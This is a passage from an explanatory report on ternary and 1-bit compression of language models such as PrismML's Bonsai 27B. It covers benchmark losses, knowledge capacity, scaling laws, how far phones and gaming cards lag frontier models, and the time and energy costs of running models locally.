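| Packing of the ternary codes | Bits per weight with scales | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 1.71 | 5.8 GB |
| Five codes to a byte | 1.75 | 6.0 GB |
| Map of the zeros, plus signs for the rest | 1.83 | 6.2 GB |
| Two-bit slots, one scale per 128 weights | 2.125 | 7.3 GB |
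| Two-bit slots, one scale per 64 weights | 2.25 | 7.7 GB |

Packing five codes to a byte uses more than the minimum space, partly because 128 is not a multiple of five. Each group of 128 codes needs 26 bytes, and the last byte is partly empty. The bottom row shows the layout that llama.cpp, a popular free program for running local models, supports without modification.

The middle row is a layout proposed by Georganas and colleagues, who found that zeros made up as much as 51.5 percent of the weights in the 29 ternary models they examined. It uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and, if it isn't, a second bit for the sign. If z is the share of zeros, this averages 2 − z bits per weight, not counting scales. It produced smaller files than packing five weights into each byte for 26 of the 29 models. Bonsai 27B was one of the exceptions, because only 30 percent of its weights are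 zero. Better packing is therefore unlikely to make the ternary build fit comfortably on today's iPhones.

### Training with low-bit weights or converting a finished model

A developer can train a model with ternary weights from the start. The computer keeps a precise copy of every weight. At each step, it rounds the copies to −1, 0 or +1, runs the model with the rounded values, works out how the weights should change, and applies that small correction to the precise copies. A rounded value changes only after many corrections have accumulated in the same direction. When training ends, the developer can discard the precise copies.

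Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B, the best-known model of this kind, has 2 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it matches a 16-bit model of the same size on standard benchmarks and takes 3.55 times less memory. This is good evidence that a small model with ternary weights can be useful, but 2 billion weights are few by current standards.

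Developers can train a low-bit model from the start, which takes a full training run for each one, or convert a model that is already trained. The simplest conversions round the weights once and adjust them to limit the error. More thorough ones continue training while rounding, so that the model can adapt to its coarser weights. PrismML converts Alibaba's Qwen models, and the personal website's note on Bonsai 27B describes the compression as built in during training.

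Conversion has produced much larger low-bit models than training from scratch. Of the 29 models that Georganas and colleagues measured, the largest they describe as trained from scratch in ternary form has 8 billion weights, while the largest conversion, of another Qwen model, has 235 billion. For now, the ability of the best low-bit models depends mainly on how much of an existing model's ability survives conversion.

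The number of bits alone is a poor guide to how good a compressed model will be, because the compression method also matters a lot. PrismML compared several builds of Qwen3.6 27B on 15 benchmarks. The uncompressed model averaged 85.1 percent, and a conventional "4-bit" build scored almost exactly the same. A conventional "2-bit" build, which really uses 2.8 bits per weight, averaged 72.7 percent, while PrismML's ternary build averaged 80.5 percent with far fewer bits.

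### What the first Bonsai 27B lost

PrismML published these scores for each skill in July 2026. The last column is calculated from them and shows how much more often the 1-bit build fails than the original.

| Skill | Uncompressed | Ternary | 1-bit | Rise in failures at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 77% |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 60% |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70% |
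| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 58% |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 57% |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 47% |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 59% |

PrismML describes mathematics and coding as "nearly untouched". That is roughly right for mathematics if measured in points, since it lost 3.6 while tool use lost 14. But the failure rate in mathematics rose from 4.7 to 8.3 percent, a slightly larger proportional rise than in tool use. The damage looks fairly even across skills, and much of the difference in points comes from how hard each test was for the original model.

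The difference in points still matters to users, because the 1-bit build gets one mathematics answer in twelve wrong but fails about one time in three when it operates other software.

The ternary build also lost more on harder tests. It did slightly better than the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and lost 0.2 points on the harder MATH-500. On the 2026 questions of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, it fell from 93.3 to 87.5. In tool use, it lost under 3 points on a test of whether the model calls functions correctly, but more than 9 on τ²-Bench, where the model has to help a simulated customer over a whole conversation.

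### Long tasks and the limits of an average

In September 2026 PrismML reported a much smaller loss. Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, a conversion of the newer Qwen3.8 27B, averaged 83.9, or 98.2 percent of the uncompressed model's 85.4. It followed instructions slightly better than the original, and PrismML called the result "practically 'lossless'".

Two months later PrismML released an improved version and published results on longer tasks. *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* shows that the September model had lost far more ability than its average score suggested.

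| Test | Uncompressed Qwen3.8 | Bonsai 2 (September) | Bonsai 2.5 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE (longer software tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (working at a command line) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (errands across simulated apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench (conversations with tool use) | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
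| LiveCodeBench (single programming problems) | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

A slightly higher error rate at each step can make many more tasks fail. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets 99.65 percent of steps right completes 93 percent of tasks, while one that gets 96.7 percent right completes only 51 percent. A drop of about three points in accuracy per step would be enough to explain the AppWorld result. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, but Bonsai 2 also tended to reason for too long and repeat itself, which PrismML set out to fix.

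Bonsai 2.5 has the same size and kind of weights as its predecessor. It recovered most of the lost ability because PrismML changed the training, so the September losses did not come from a hard limit on what 1.76 bits per weight can do. The comparison with uncompressed Qwen3.8 slightly favors Bonsai 2.5, though, because PrismML trained it specifically to use tools over many steps. Bonsai 2.5 beats Qwen3.8 on τ³-Bench, so some of the improvement may be new skill rather than recovered ability. Qwen3.8 might also improve with the same extra training.

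Despite its gains elsewhere, Bonsai 2.5 scores slightly lower than Bonsai 2 on LiveCodeBench, and it averages 82.1 on 16 general benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the original, according to KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

Users' tests are small but support some caution. In *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, Bartlett (2026) gave both models 47 requests to sort. An ordinary 4-bit build of Qwen3.8 got 19 completely right and Bonsai 2 got 12, though Bonsai 2 wrote 1.8 times as fast. Every lost item went wrong in the same field of the answer. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few items, but a compressed model can evidently fail at one thing while its average stays high.

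KIberblick also collected reports on Bonsai 2.5 from the discussion site Hacker News. In one user's test of eight long agent tasks, the new version solved five, the same number as the old one, but took 17 percent fewer steps and 29 percent less time. For another user, the model built a working Tetris clone on its own. On a third user's older laptop, it reached its output limit while writing a simple loan calculator and produced nothing usable. These reports suggest a smaller improvement than PrismML's scores do, although eight tasks are too few to reliably show even a large improvement.

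### What the phone evidence covers

The results for Bonsai 2 and 2.5 are weak evidence of how well a model on a phone can perform, because both are ternary models of about 5.9 GB, and an app on a 12 GB iPhone can use only 6 GB. PrismML lists the iPhone among the devices that Bonsai 2.5 supports, but the model also needs memory for its working data.

The best evidence for a 27-billion-weight model on a phone is therefore still the 1-bit build from July, which scored 76.1 against 85.0. PrismML has not published results for that build on the long tasks on which Bonsai 2 did poorly. Apart from vision, the July build's worst results were on following instructions and using tools, so it would probably do poorly on long tasks too.

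Phone owners have also had a newer option since October, when PrismML (2026) released ternary models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. At 1.75 bits per weight, the largest would take about 2 GB, half as much as the 1-bit model. That would leave plenty of memory for long documents, and the model could run about twice as fast. It could also be more capable, but only if a phone's memory is better used for more bits per weight than for more weights.

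### How many facts a weight can hold

A model needs to store facts as well as skills, and its file size sets a hard limit on how many facts it can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how close real training comes to such limits. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. For example, a birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. A model that always gives the right date has learned all 16 bits, while one that can only rule out half the dates has learned 1 bit.

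Models of many sizes and designs learned about 2 bits of facts per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared only 100 times. Converting the models to 8 bits per weight did not reduce the amount they stored, but converting them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of facts per weight.

If each weight can store 2 bits of facts, a model with 27.3 billion weights could hold about 55 billion bits of facts. PrismML's 1-bit version contains only about 31 billion bits in total, and its ternary version about 47 billion. If Alibaba's original model was storing as many facts as it could, both conversions must have lost some of them, however well they were done.

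Qwen3.6 probably stored fewer facts than its weights could hold. Models learn from a great deal of text that contains few useful facts, and many facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, training on seven parts junk to one part useful text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. The conventional 4-bit build of Qwen3.6 also lost almost nothing on PrismML's benchmarks, although a 4-bit conversion destroyed about two thirds of the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. This is likely both because Qwen3.6 had spare capacity and because the benchmarks mainly tested well-known facts.

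In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) extended the method to ternary weights. They trained small models from scratch at five levels of precision and gave each more facts than it could hold. The table shows their results for models of about 25 million weights. For low-bit models, it shows the better result from two training schedules. The last column divides the stored facts by the number of bits in each weight, leaving out the scales.

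| Precision | Bits of facts per weight | Bits of facts per bit of storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit | 1.68 | 0.21 |
| 4-bit | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 3-bit | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Ternary | 0.41 | 0.26 |

A ternary weight stored a quarter as much information as a 16-bit weight but took up about a tenth of the space. For a fixed amount of memory, 3-bit and 4-bit models stored the most. The ternary models came fairly close, though the table slightly overstates how well they did because Paudel and Sheshappanavar kept some parts of every low-bit model at 4 bits.

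If the ternary figure held for 27.3 billion weights, the model could store about 11 billion bits of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. But the ternary figure comes from a result at 25 million weights, about a thousandth as many, so it is only a hint that a low-bit model of Bonsai's size can still store a lot of general knowledge.

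The loss also depends on how much information the model is given to store per weight. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained their 50-million-weight models on facts worth about 0.4 bits per weight, the ternary version stored 78 percent as much as the 16-bit version. At 2.25 bits per weight, using the same common training schedule, it stored only 6 percent as much.

The 6 percent figure reflects a failure during training as well as a lack of space. The overfilled ternary models first learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced this to the month of birth, which the models never learned to predict. The weights that produce month names kept growing until the models made wrong predictions with high confidence. Making the month predictable from the person's first name prevented the collapse, as did a training schedule that spent less time at the harmful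 settings. Most of the models' other predictions stayed the same, and Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models really lost.

The tests of conversion are more worrying for models like Bonsai. Three standard methods of rounding a finished model to fewer than 4 bits per weight left it with no measurable facts. Further training with ternary weights worked much better, bringing the model to about the level of a ternary model trained from scratch. PrismML's method seems closer to this second approach, but a model that was full of facts before conversion would probably still lose many of them.

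### Why recall may suffer more than reasoning

Reasoning should survive better than recall of obscure facts. The steps for solving an equation appear in many examples, so the model has many chances to relearn them during conversion, and it can correct mistakes as it works. But it can't deduce an obscure person's birthday, so it loses that fact for good if the conversion erases it and the text used for further training doesn't mention it.

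PrismML's comparison of two conversions of Qwen3.6 fits this explanation.

| Build | Bits per weight | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 93.3 | 87.8 | 93.4 |
| Conventional "2-bit" | 2.8 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 88.9 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 87.5 | 82.8 | 88.1 |

Conventional rounding ruined the model's ability to work through long problems but left its academic knowledge mostly intact. PrismML's conversion preserved nearly all of the model's reasoning but scored slightly lower than the conventional build on knowledge, probably because training can restore general skills more easily than individual facts. The 88.1 percent on MMLU-Redux probably overstates what the model can recall, since it is a multiple-choice test on subjects that textbooks cover well.

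In Bonsai 2, too, failures rose most in the category that combines knowledge and reasoning, by about 20 percent, compared with 3 percent in coding. The combined category includes a test of reading long documents, so it doesn't measure recall alone.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested how well 27 publicly available models, with between 0.35 and 14 billion weights, could use 429 rare English words in sentences and then define them. At about 2.6 bits per weight, the models with under 2 billion weights gave 20 to 67 percent fewer correct definitions than before compression, though most could still write sentences containing the words. One model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song before compression, but afterwards wrote fluently about taking "a dirge through Europe".

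Larger models held up much better. Among three Qwen2.5 models with the same vocabulary, the one with 1.5 billion weights lost 67 percent of its definitions, while the one with 7 billion lost under 4 percent. This is reassuring for Bonsai 27B, which is larger still. But Singh and colleagues tested nothing below 2.6 bits, and even a rare word is much better known than most facts about most people.

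Other research makes the pattern less certain. Singh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and others in which compressed models with 8 or 9 billion weights lost more accuracy on popular people and places than on rare ones. They also describe an analysis by Zhou and others of 293 compressed versions of Qwen3 and Llama-3, which found that the number of bits mattered most for reasoning, while memorization depended more on how much sample text the compression program used. Recall is therefore not always the first ability to decline, and the compression method may matter more than the type of ability.

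For many uses, weaker recall is manageable because a laptop can store reference books for the model to search, so the model can look up facts it doesn't remember. This works only if the user knows what to collect and the model can still use it well.

### More weights or more bits

The 1-bit Bonsai 27B occupies 3.9 GB, which could instead hold a model with about 7 billion weights at 4.5 bits each. Compressing a model to one bit per weight gives a phone new abilities only if the compressed model is better than a smaller model that takes up the same space.

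Researchers have tried to answer this question with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that lowering the precision acts like removing some of the weights. *QuEST* (2025) expresses the same idea in this form:

loss = A × (N × e)^−α + B × D^−β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the worth of one low-precision weight compared with a full-precision one. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. If two models are trained on the same text, the one with the larger N × e performs better. Bonsai has four times as many weights as the 4-bit model of the same size in bytes, so to perform better, each of its 1-bit weights has to be worth more than a quarter of a 4-bit weight.

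Experiments on models trained from scratch suggest that models with one- or two-bit weights have difficulty matching 4-bit models of the same size in memory. *QuEST* successfully trained models with 1-bit weights, but quality for a given size was best at around 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3. To break even, a ternary weight stored in 1.75 bits must be worth 39 percent of a 4-bit weight. Paudel and Sheshappanavar calculate from the formula of Kumar and colleagues that a ternary weight is worth only about 25 percent of a 16-bit one. *pQuant* (2026) tested 1-bit models with up to 1.3 billion weights and found that adding weights did not by itself make up for how little each could express.

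These formulas are unreliable at such low precision. Kumar and colleagues trained models with 3 to 16 bits, so any figure for ternary weights is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that low-bit training results deviated widely from Kumar's formula. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) described knowledge of the subject as "predominantly empirical", with rival formulas in use. *QuEST* also reduced the precision of the numbers passed between a model's layers, and Bonsai's figure of 1.125 bits does not cover those numbers.

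The formulas compare two models trained from scratch on the same text, but phone owners choose between models that others have already trained. A larger model may then have an advantage. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model does more damage the more text it was trained on, and *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by compressing the same models at many stages of their training. If two models are trained on the same 30 trillion tokens, one with 27 billion weights gets about 1,100 tokens per weight and one with 7 billion gets about 4,300, so rounding should damage the larger model less.

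Few comparisons hold memory equal. PrismML mostly compares Bonsai with other compressed models that have about the same number of weights but take up much more memory. Guan and colleagues tested one 8-billion-weight model at several precisions and present ternary weights as an especially good balance of accuracy and memory. Their results do not show whether a smaller 4-bit model would have done better in the same memory.

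The developer Vilius Vystartas tested eight local models on ten coding tasks (*1-bit, 545 megabytes, zero API keys*, 2026). A 1-bit Bonsai model with 8 billion weights and a ternary Bonsai model with 4 billion each took up about 1 GB and scored 80 percent. Two 4-bit models of about 5 GB scored 82 and 83 percent. By the same measure, a 545 MB Bonsai model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test is too small to separate the models, and its tasks were probably too easy.

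A model with 27 billion weights does about four times as much arithmetic per token as one with 7 billion, even when both take up the same memory. On a phone, the larger model would take longer to process a document and would probably use more battery, so it has to be clearly better to be worth choosing.

### The test that would settle it

An outside group could settle most of this by comparing models that all fit in 4 GB. It would take several models from one family, such as Qwen, and compress each to fit: 27 billion weights at 1 bit, 18 billion with ternary weights, 9 billion at 3.5 bits and 7 billion at 4.5 bits. Each model, along with an uncompressed copy of the largest, would need the same amount of further training on the same text. Otherwise a model could score higher because it had learned new skills, not because its format was better.

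The group would then run all of them on a real phone with the same limits on time and battery. The questions would have to be new, so that no developer could have trained on them. Some should be factual questions without multiple-choice answers, sorted by how often each fact appears in ordinary text. The test should also include long tasks that require the model to use tools and recover from its own mistakes, since short tests did not reveal Bonsai 2's failures.

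If the 27-billion-weight model clearly did better on the long tasks, 1-bit compression would have made phones capable of more than before, and each further improvement in compression would add to that. If the 7-billion-weight model did as well, the 1-bit Bonsai would be impressive engineering but would give phone users little they could not already get from an ordinary 4-bit model.

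## How far personal devices lag behind the strongest models

Personal devices run less capable models than the strongest hosted ones, and they can do much less work in a day. Researchers measure the difference in ability as a capability lag, the time since the world's best model was only as good as the one on the device. The best open-weight models, which need a server, were about four months behind in early 2026. Models on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind in 2025. The evidence for phones is much weaker, and estimates range from under four months to nearly two years.

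An iPhone running Bonsai 27B nonstop at 11 tokens per second generates about 950,000 tokens a day, which is more than one person could read but too few for some long automated tasks.

### Open-weight models on any hardware

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, according to Epoch AI. Epoch compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in that period, it measured the lag from the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. A model counted as clearly better if the open-weight model scored higher in fewer than 5 percent of many recalculations, each based on a random sample of the benchmark results.

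This test favors open-weight models, because a model can pass it while probably being worse than the one it is compared with. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. But it scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by late May 2026 Kimi K2.6 was just over six months behind.

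Open-weight models don't seem to be catching up with the strongest models. From 2023 to October 2025, they lagged by an average of 3 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking in October 2026, and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning that uses photos of half-built furniture.

### One gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that cost under $2,500, lag behind the strongest models. It assumed 4-bit weights and set aside more than a quarter of the memory for 8,000 tokens of text and other working data, which left room for about 40 billion weights. It compared the trend for the best models of that size with that for the best models of any size.

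Models that run on gaming graphics cards lagged behind the strongest models by 6 to 7 months on three measures based on test questions. The lag was 12 months on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, but the gaming-card models were improving faster there than the strongest models.

Epoch AI had not repeated this estimate by late November 2026, but its index allows a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion weights, which would take about 19 GB at 4 bits. It scored 144.9, between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 (142.8) and o3 from April 2025 (147.3). By the stricter test, it was about 10 months behind. That is consistent with the older estimate, but the score is uncertain by several points and is for the version Alibaba hosts, not a compressed copy.

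Low-bit compression could shorten the lag. At 1.75 bits per weight, the same card would hold about 100 billion weights instead of 40 billion. Epoch AI expected extreme quantization to reduce the lag only modestly, because the compressed models lost so much quality. Models compressed with PrismML's methods now lose less quality, so the benefit may be larger.

Larger laptops already show some of this benefit. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47, although the laptop had 128 GB of memory at both dates. The 2026 model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to roughly two bits per weight. The score seems to come from the uncompressed model, so the laptop's version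 is probably somewhat weaker.

### Estimates for phones

In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) estimates that phones lag the strongest models by 23 months, because Google's Gemma 4 E4B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o about that long after GPT-4o's release. The comparison is based on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so it is weak evidence about other abilities.

Epoch AI's data on small models provide other estimates of the lag. Many of these models have 8 billion weights or fewer and would fit on a 12 GB iPhone at 4 bits per weight. For each of two examples from 2025, the table shows how long before its release a leading model had scored higher.

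| Model | Weights | Released | Lag on GPQA-Diamond (science) | Lag on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen3 | 8 billion | May 2025 | 8 months | 11 months |
| Tencent's Hunyuan 4B | 4 billion | August 2025 | 11 months | At least 17 months |

LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B was less than four months behind on the science test in March 2025, but the data include no other score for it. Hunyuan's lag is at least six months longer on one test than on the other, so a single figure for phones would be misleading. A year or two is a reasonable guess for general use. The 1-bit Bonsai 27B is hard to place in this range. The model it was compressed from would fit on a gaming card, but Bonsai fails about 60 percent more often than that model. Testing Bonsai on the same tests as older hosted models would show how many months compression adds to the lag.

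Most people don't own a phone that can run Bonsai 27B. Apple's best phone of 2024, the iPhone 16 Pro, has 8 GB of memory. If an app can use half of that, the model's 3.9 GB of weights would leave almost no memory for the conversation. The first iPhones with 12 GB went on sale in September 2025. If people replace their iPhones every four years, only about a third of those in use in December 2026 were sold since then, and those include the standard iPhone 17, which has only 8 GB. Many expensive Android phones have 12 GB or more, but cheaper ones usually have less.

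Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 and early 2026, as data centres bought more of the supply. Higher prices give phone makers a reason to add memory slowly, and make compression more valuable.

### Why benchmarks may understate the gap

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI warns that this is more likely with small open-weight models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse than hosted ones on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low. It also notes that leading companies don't release all their best models, so the strongest models may be better than any released so far.

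Small models can also seem better in conversation than they are. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though OpenAI's mini models often do worse at recalling facts. So someone chatting with a phone's model may notice little difference from a stronger model until they ask about something obscure.

Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to whether a model is useful for work. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the leading models on some tests in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they think open-weight models became capable of many of the same programming and agent tasks as the leading hosted models only in mid-2026, about a year and a half after R1's test results.

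In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a supporter of local AI, expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. In AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as a hosted model from November 2025. This forecast therefore implies a lag of about two years for long hacking tasks on a gaming card, at least twice Epoch AI's general estimate.

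Most of the known problems make small models look closer to the frontier than they are, but some errors could have the opposite effect. AISI did not tune its setup to get the best out of open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### A constant lag and a fixed level of danger

If the lag stays the same, people can reasonably disagree about whether that is reassuring. Suppose the best model reaches a dangerous level of ability at time T, and a given device is always L months behind:

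time at which the device reaches that level = T + L

A government or company that wants to stay ahead can accept this lag, because its own models will have improved by the time personal devices match today's strongest ones. The lag doesn't resolve fears about what a person could do with a model that capable, because personal devices will eventually run one anyway, and a longer lag only gives society more time to prepare.

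In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open-weight models also help defenders, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach. Papadatos, a critic of such releases, replies that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

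The same result on AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", can support either view. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. By July an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had done so too. It succeeded in one of ten attempts when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it shortly before the planned release of its weights (CAISI, 2026).

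Kimi K3 matched the first success only three months later, but it was much less reliable than the leading models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, two of which completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code, the most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing. The leading models did this on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did it on none.

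The Americans had a large lead, but a model that succeeds once in ten attempts may already be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 65 percent. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, though, and on a real network failed attempts might alert them.

Open-weight models can also attack real software. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

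None of these models is close to fitting on a phone. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz, about a hundred times as many as Bonsai 27B. Forkast gives its size as 1.4 TB. Compressed to 1.125 bits per weight, it would still take about 390 GB, 65 times what an iPhone app can use. Some desktop computers have 512 GB of memory and could hold it at that size, but it might not work well after such severe compression. A phone would need a much smaller model with the same hacking ability, and nobody has shown that such a model is possible.

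### How long a job takes

The table compares Bonsai's 1-bit build on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip and a gaming card. PrismML reports up to 163 tokens per second on the RTX 5090. The hacking figures are the maximum number of tokens AISI allowed per attempt.

| Job | Tokens | iPhone | Laptop | Gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with long reasoning | 5,000 | 7.6 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 31 seconds |
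| One attempt at a short hacking task | 2.5 million | 2.6 days | 16 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 100,000 posts of 50 tokens | 5 million | 5.3 days | 32 hours | 8.5 hours |
| One attempt at "The Last Ones" | 100 million | 105 days | 26 days | 7 days |

The times for hacking are upper limits because they assume the model writes every token. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, reads most of the tokens it processes. It usually receives the whole history again at each step, and the token count probably includes these repeats. AISI's runs with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about $85 each, or 85 cents per million tokens. That is far less than Anthropic charges for new text, so most of the tokens were probably repeats already stored on its servers.

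A phone can also keep text it has already processed. If an attempt at "The Last Ones" involved writing 1 million tokens and reading 5 million new ones, an iPhone would need about 25 hours to write and, at 111 tokens per second, 13 hours to read. But even with a compressed cache, the phone can hold only about 20,000 tokens at a time, so it would have to discard much of the history and sometimes reread parts of it. The attempt could take from a few days to a few months. The larger problem is that a model good enough to complete the attack doesn't fit on the phone.

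Posts are more practical because each one is short and doesn't depend on the others. The phone could write 19,000 posts a day. Puri also found in simulations that ordinary hardware could produce enough text for a disinformation campaign.

All the longer jobs need a charger. A full battery lasts for about 67,000 tokens, so one answer of 5,000 tokens uses about 7 percent of a charge, and a job of 5 million tokens would use about 75 charges. Heat has so far been a smaller problem, since the phone barely slowed down in PrismML's continuous run. Running for days while plugged in would be a harder test because charging also produces heat.

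### Energy and the advantage of serving many people

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested how many ordinary questions local models could answer. They gave more than 20 models about a million single questions, half of them from real conversations with ChatGPT and most of the rest testing reasoning. A chat answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The best local model succeeded on 71.3 percent of questions in 2025, up from 23.2 percent for the best in 2023.

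The study's best-known figure is higher, at 88.7 percent, but it applies only if software sends each question to a local model that will get it right, whenever one exists. Real software can't reliably identify that model in advance, and with so many models, one will sometimes be right by luck. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also needs a powerful computer.

The results on a phone were much weaker. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit model with 4 billion weights answered 38 percent of a smaller set of questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. The same model on a desktop with Apple's M4 Max chip answered 44.5 percent correctly and took 3.5 seconds per question. Bonsai 27B would probably do better than this small model, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test any model below 4 bits on the phone.

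The phone did surprisingly well on energy. The next table converts the measurements into correct answers per kilojoule, the energy a 10-watt phone uses in 100 seconds. The B200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Hardware | Model | Correct answers per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| B200 serving one user | Qwen3-8B | 0.09 |
| M4 Max desktop | Qwen3-4B | 0.53 |
| B200 serving 64 users | Qwen3-8B | 1.05 |
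| iPhone 16 Pro | Qwen3-4B | 1.09 |
| B200 serving 64 users | gpt-oss-120b | 1.32 |

The models and questions differ, so small differences in the table mean little. But the B200 becomes 12 to 20 times as efficient when it serves 64 users at once, which makes it about as efficient as the phone while running a larger model. At that load, it also answers about 1.6 questions per second, or some 60 in the time the phone takes to answer one.

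Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, as an agent on 80 command-line tasks. It completed 37.5 percent of them on an M4 Max desktop with 128 GB of memory, and 39.7 percent on a server with eight H100 chips. The desktop took 11 times as long and used nearly three times as much energy. With so few tasks, the difference in success could be due to chance, but the difference in speed is too large for that. People who own an expensive computer can therefore make up for much of the hardware gap by waiting longer.

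The gap between how much text data centres and personal devices can produce is probably growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's data centres can produce grows three- to fourfold each year. By comparison, the iPhone 18 Pro might generate text about 50 percent faster than its predecessor because of its faster memory. Demand for hosted models is growing even faster than data centre capacity, about tenfold a year, so hosted models may become expensive or hard to get, and some people may turn to local ones instead.

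### Work that fits a phone, a laptop or neither

A phone suits work that is short, occasional and private, such as drafting a letter, translating a message or summarising a few pages. These tasks take seconds or minutes, and a model a year or two behind the frontier can often do them well. Some harmful tasks fit the same description, including writing threats, fraudulent e-mails or false posts. Asking a few dangerous questions also fits, and Ord made this an exception to the argument that scarce computing power limits misuse. Speed hardly matters for those questions, and the danger depends on how much knowledge the model contains.

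A laptop or gaming graphics card can also handle overnight jobs, such as sorting thousands of documents or working on a program. Long attacks on company networks still need models that run on servers or very large desktops, and a service for thousands of people needs a data centre.

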